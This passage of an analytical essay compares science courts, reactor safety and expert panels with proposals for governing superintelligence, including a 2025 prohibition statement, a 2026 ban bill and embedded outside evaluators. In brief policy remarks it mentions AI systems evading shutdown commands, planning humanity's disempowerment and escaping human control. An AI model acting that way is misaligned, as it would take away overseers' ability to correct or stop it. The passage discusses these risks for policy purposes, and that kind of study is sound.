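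In 1977, Minnesota's governor tried and failed to convene a science court on a power line. Banks concludes that such a court could help with a narrow dispute among scientists, but not once the public has joined in.

Mazur learned more from small trials at universities. In one, he asked two scientists who thought power lines were dangerous to list their factual claims, then sent the list to scientists on the other side. The opponents called the claims vague and untestable, but found them much better after the first two rewrote them. These scientists had testified in the same hearings without discussing their disagreement directly. Across the trials, the two sides usually disagreed about fewer facts than they had expected.

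The remaining disagreements were always ones that nobody had the data to resolve. Mazur concluded that the court didn't need judges, because a judge could only report that existing knowledge gave no answer, and the two sides could work that out with a referee. His recommendation was close to the later project in which AI sceptics and worried experts looked for the questions that divided them.

He also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted a science court and the winning side had to be pushed into one. A government could overcome the winning side's reluctance by making attendance compulsory, but not by improving the procedure.

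Jasanoff thinks the whole design is mistaken, because adversaries harden their positions and the important disputes mix facts with values. The closest real example she gives of such a design is a board of three scientists that reviewed the sweetener aspartame for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The board identified the scientific disagreements fairly well and asked for more tests on whether aspartame caused brain tumours. The FDA overrode the board and approved the sweetener for some uses.

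Mazur replies that his trials never had serious trouble separating facts from policy. For example, people could discuss whether leaking chemicals had made Love Canal residents ill without discussing what anyone owed them. Both may be right. Whether a chemical causes tumours is a question of fact, but the aspartame board also had to judge how much evidence was enough, which depends on how bad it would be to err in either direction.

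### Changing the technology

Engineers sometimes make a dispute less important without resolving it. They did this with the dispute over low-dose radiation by cutting reactor emissions to a hundredth of the old limit or less. Regulators then lowered the limit to match.

Weinberg described this as moving the question from trans-science towards science, because at zero emissions every scientist would agree that there was no danger. But it also moved the question the other way by making the effect even harder to measure, since testing a dose a hundred times smaller takes 10,000 times as many mice, or 80 trillion instead of 8 billion. The answer mattered less, however, because if harm is proportional to dose, the possible number of deaths also fell to a hundredth.

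A second way to do this, he said, was to reduce the harm instead of the exposure. If doctors could immunise people against cancer, few would care whether a tiny dose of radiation might cause it.

The participants are mainly engineers, the companies that employ them and the regulators who push them. They make the product safer without anyone having to win the scientific argument. But this works only if engineers know which change reduces the danger and someone pays for it. Weinberg complained that safety systems had come to dominate the design of American reactors, but he still thought the emphasis on safety was an advantage and gave public debate some of the credit for it.

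The AI equivalent would be to build systems that deliver most of the benefits with less of the danger. Hardin reports that supporters of the 2025 statement want "controllable AI tools" for particular problems in health, energy and education. The comparison with reactors is imperfect in two ways. A cleaner reactor produces the same electricity as a dirty one, whereas a less autonomous AI system may be less useful, so customers have a reason to prefer the riskier product. Inspectors could also measure a hundredfold fall in emissions at the plant, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much a design change reduces the chance of losing control of an AI system.

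### A ban until scientists agree

The statement that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025 makes science part of the decision on whether to allow superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and five Nobel laureates, and more than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

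A scientific consensus on a trans-scientific question may not be possible. Experts can agree without a test, as they did when they called the failure of all a reactor's safety rods at once extremely unlikely, but such an agreement is a shared opinion. A consensus is scientific only if feasible research can persuade people who began with different views, and once that research exists, the question is no longer trans-scientific.

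The prohibition would therefore last as long as the question stayed beyond science. If the ignorance is temporary, as Brooks would put it, the condition gives companies a strong reason to pay for safety research. If it is permanent, the ban would be permanent too, whatever the signatories intended. The signatories themselves differ on whether the proposal is a ban. The AI researcher Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

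The reverse rule would let companies build superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that it is dangerous. On today's evidence, the statement's rule forbids what the reverse rule allows, although both refer to the same science. They differ in what they allow until scientists agree, and that is a choice about values. The signatories make this choice openly by putting the burden on the developers. It would become a science charade only if a government claimed that the scientific evidence had settled the choice.

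The word "broad" also leaves room for boundary work. No reasonable threshold would be met today, since the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. But if opinion shifted, people would argue about whose opinion counted. AI companies employ many of the people who know the systems best, and their employees might agree earlier or later than others. CERN's safety group reached a consensus that its collider was safe, but all five members worked at CERN.

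The second condition, public support, at least prevents scientists from lifting the prohibition on their own. In the institute's poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Its published summary includes no provision for lifting the ban if scientists came to agree. The bill would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and companies would then need the department's approval to deploy their systems. A board of AI experts would give the department independent technical advice. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti reported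 that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

One of the two definitions in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models can already do many kinds of work as well as a skilled person, so this definition might ban products that people now use. The 2025 statement sets a much higher bar, covering only systems that outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Cappelletti's report on the bill gives the definition as "exceeds", which would allow a system exactly as able as a person, while the summary's wording would ban it.

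The second definition covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Nobody can safely test for this ability directly, so the department would have to infer it from weaker evidence, and a company would have a strong incentive to dispute the inference in court. Like Wagner's agencies, the department would be legally required to make a scientific finding without enough science to support one, and it would be tempted to present a cautious judgement as a measurement.

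Another part of the bill avoids some of this trouble. The department would supervise the removal of particular dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Testers can look for these abilities, though failing to find them would not prove that they were gone. Wagner's figures suggest that officials would write such rules much faster than they would reach a general finding of safety. But a model could pass every listed test and still be dangerous in a way nobody had listed.

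### International panels

A panel of scientists can also report to many governments at once. One model is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose expert authors controlled its content. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments more power, because their representatives approve its main summaries line by line. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly voted to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which will summarise research without prescribing policies.

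Governments find it harder to disown a summary they approved themselves, but approval also lets them weaken it. Independent authors can write what they think, but governments can then ignore them, as the FDA ignored the aspartame board.

Jasanoff's study of American advisory panels supports closer contact with the people who have to act. One panel reviewed sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe allergic reactions and some deaths. It first recommended warning labels, but after a public meeting with consumer groups, food companies and scientists, it decided labels would not protect everyone and recommended banning some uses, such as on fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA agreed, and nobody seriously opposed the ban.

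That was an easier case than AI, because doctors had already reported patients who reacted to sulfites. The lack of opposition shows that people accepted the decision, not that it was correct. Jasanoff warns against trusting a small group of experts too far, citing Britain in the 1990s, which had widely respected advisers on mad cow disease.

She also finds that people in different countries trust experts for different reasons. Americans look for professional standing, the British for a record of good judgement and public service, and Germans for a committee that represents every relevant point of view. An international panel on AI would have to satisfy all of these expectations. It could still usefully report how far experts disagree and which research might narrow their disagreement, but it could not tell governments how much risk to accept.

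### Evaluators inside the companies

Panels mostly summarise published research, but much of the important evidence about AI is inside companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six staff of the testing organisation METR access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Those evaluators also publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

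Letting outside evaluators see a model during training is better than having them rely on questionnaires and interviews, because they can raise a problem before the company has committed itself to a release. Similarly, Jasanoff found that government advisers tended to disagree more with an agency the later it consulted them.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but the law gives bank examiners their access, and their agency can order a bank to change its practices. AI companies choose their evaluators, agree on the scope of the work with them and could end the arrangement. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to offend it, and even those who don't may come to share its assumptions, as Green believed the Atomic Energy Commission's staff had. They can report that a safeguard failed, but the company still decides whether to release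 the model.

### Risk without consent

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even a government may restrict AI because of an estimated probability of extinction. They argue that officials who limit people's freedom owe the public an explanation. If the reason is a forecast, the forecaster has to supply that explanation, and in their view forecasters of AI extinction have only guesses. A liberal state, they say, should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this matters most when a restriction burdens some people more than others. For example, if a government stopped companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, the businesses and individuals who use those models would bear more of the burden, though they may not believe in the danger.

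The obvious reply is that building superintelligence also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute complains that the developers never asked humanity "if this is OK". If they are wrong about the danger, everyone else dies too. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that the risk is small enough to take. Liberal states have always restricted actions that endanger others, so the principle protects AI companies only if building superintelligence doesn't endanger others, which is the point in dispute.

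But if the reply means that nobody may impose a risk without everyone's consent, it would also rule out driving a car or opening a power station. A ban on AI would also affect people who hadn't agreed to it, including patients who died waiting for a medicine that AI would have discovered. Most societies accept driving because the risk is small and well measured, nearly everyone benefits from the roads, and victims can claim compensation. AI also offers widespread benefits, but the risk that it causes human extinction is unmeasured, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

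The lack of consent is therefore a good reason for the public to make the decision together rather than leave it to a few companies or to the scientists who fear them, but it isn't a reason for any particular decision. The 64 per cent poll result is some evidence of what Americans want, but a campaigning organisation published it, and Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people at risk.

People can contribute to such a decision without estimating the probability of extinction. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, proposes that when prediction fails, governments should ask how they have framed the problem, who is most vulnerable, who gains and loses, and what they can learn from experience. Weinberg similarly invoked the saying that a person whose shoe pinches can tell the shoemaker something. This works better for harms people have already experienced, such as lost jobs or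 unreliable chatbots, than for an unprecedented catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. A reader replied that the policies should also be good if the risk is high. Together, these conditions make a sensible test, because people who disagree about the danger can still accept the same policy. Under the invented costs used earlier, compulsory safety tests would pass it and a long pause would not.

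The test doesn't settle what to do if the modest measures don't work. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that only refraining from building superintelligence would be enough. If they are right, a legislature that limits itself to policies everyone can accept will fail to prevent the catastrophe. A legislature that follows them will give up enormous benefits for nothing if they are wrong. Either way, it has to act on a belief that many reasonable citizens reject. Democracies usually handle such disagreements by letting the majority decide and allowing a later majority to reverse the decision. A later majority could lift a ban, but it might be unable to undo the creation of a superintelligent system that had escaped human control.
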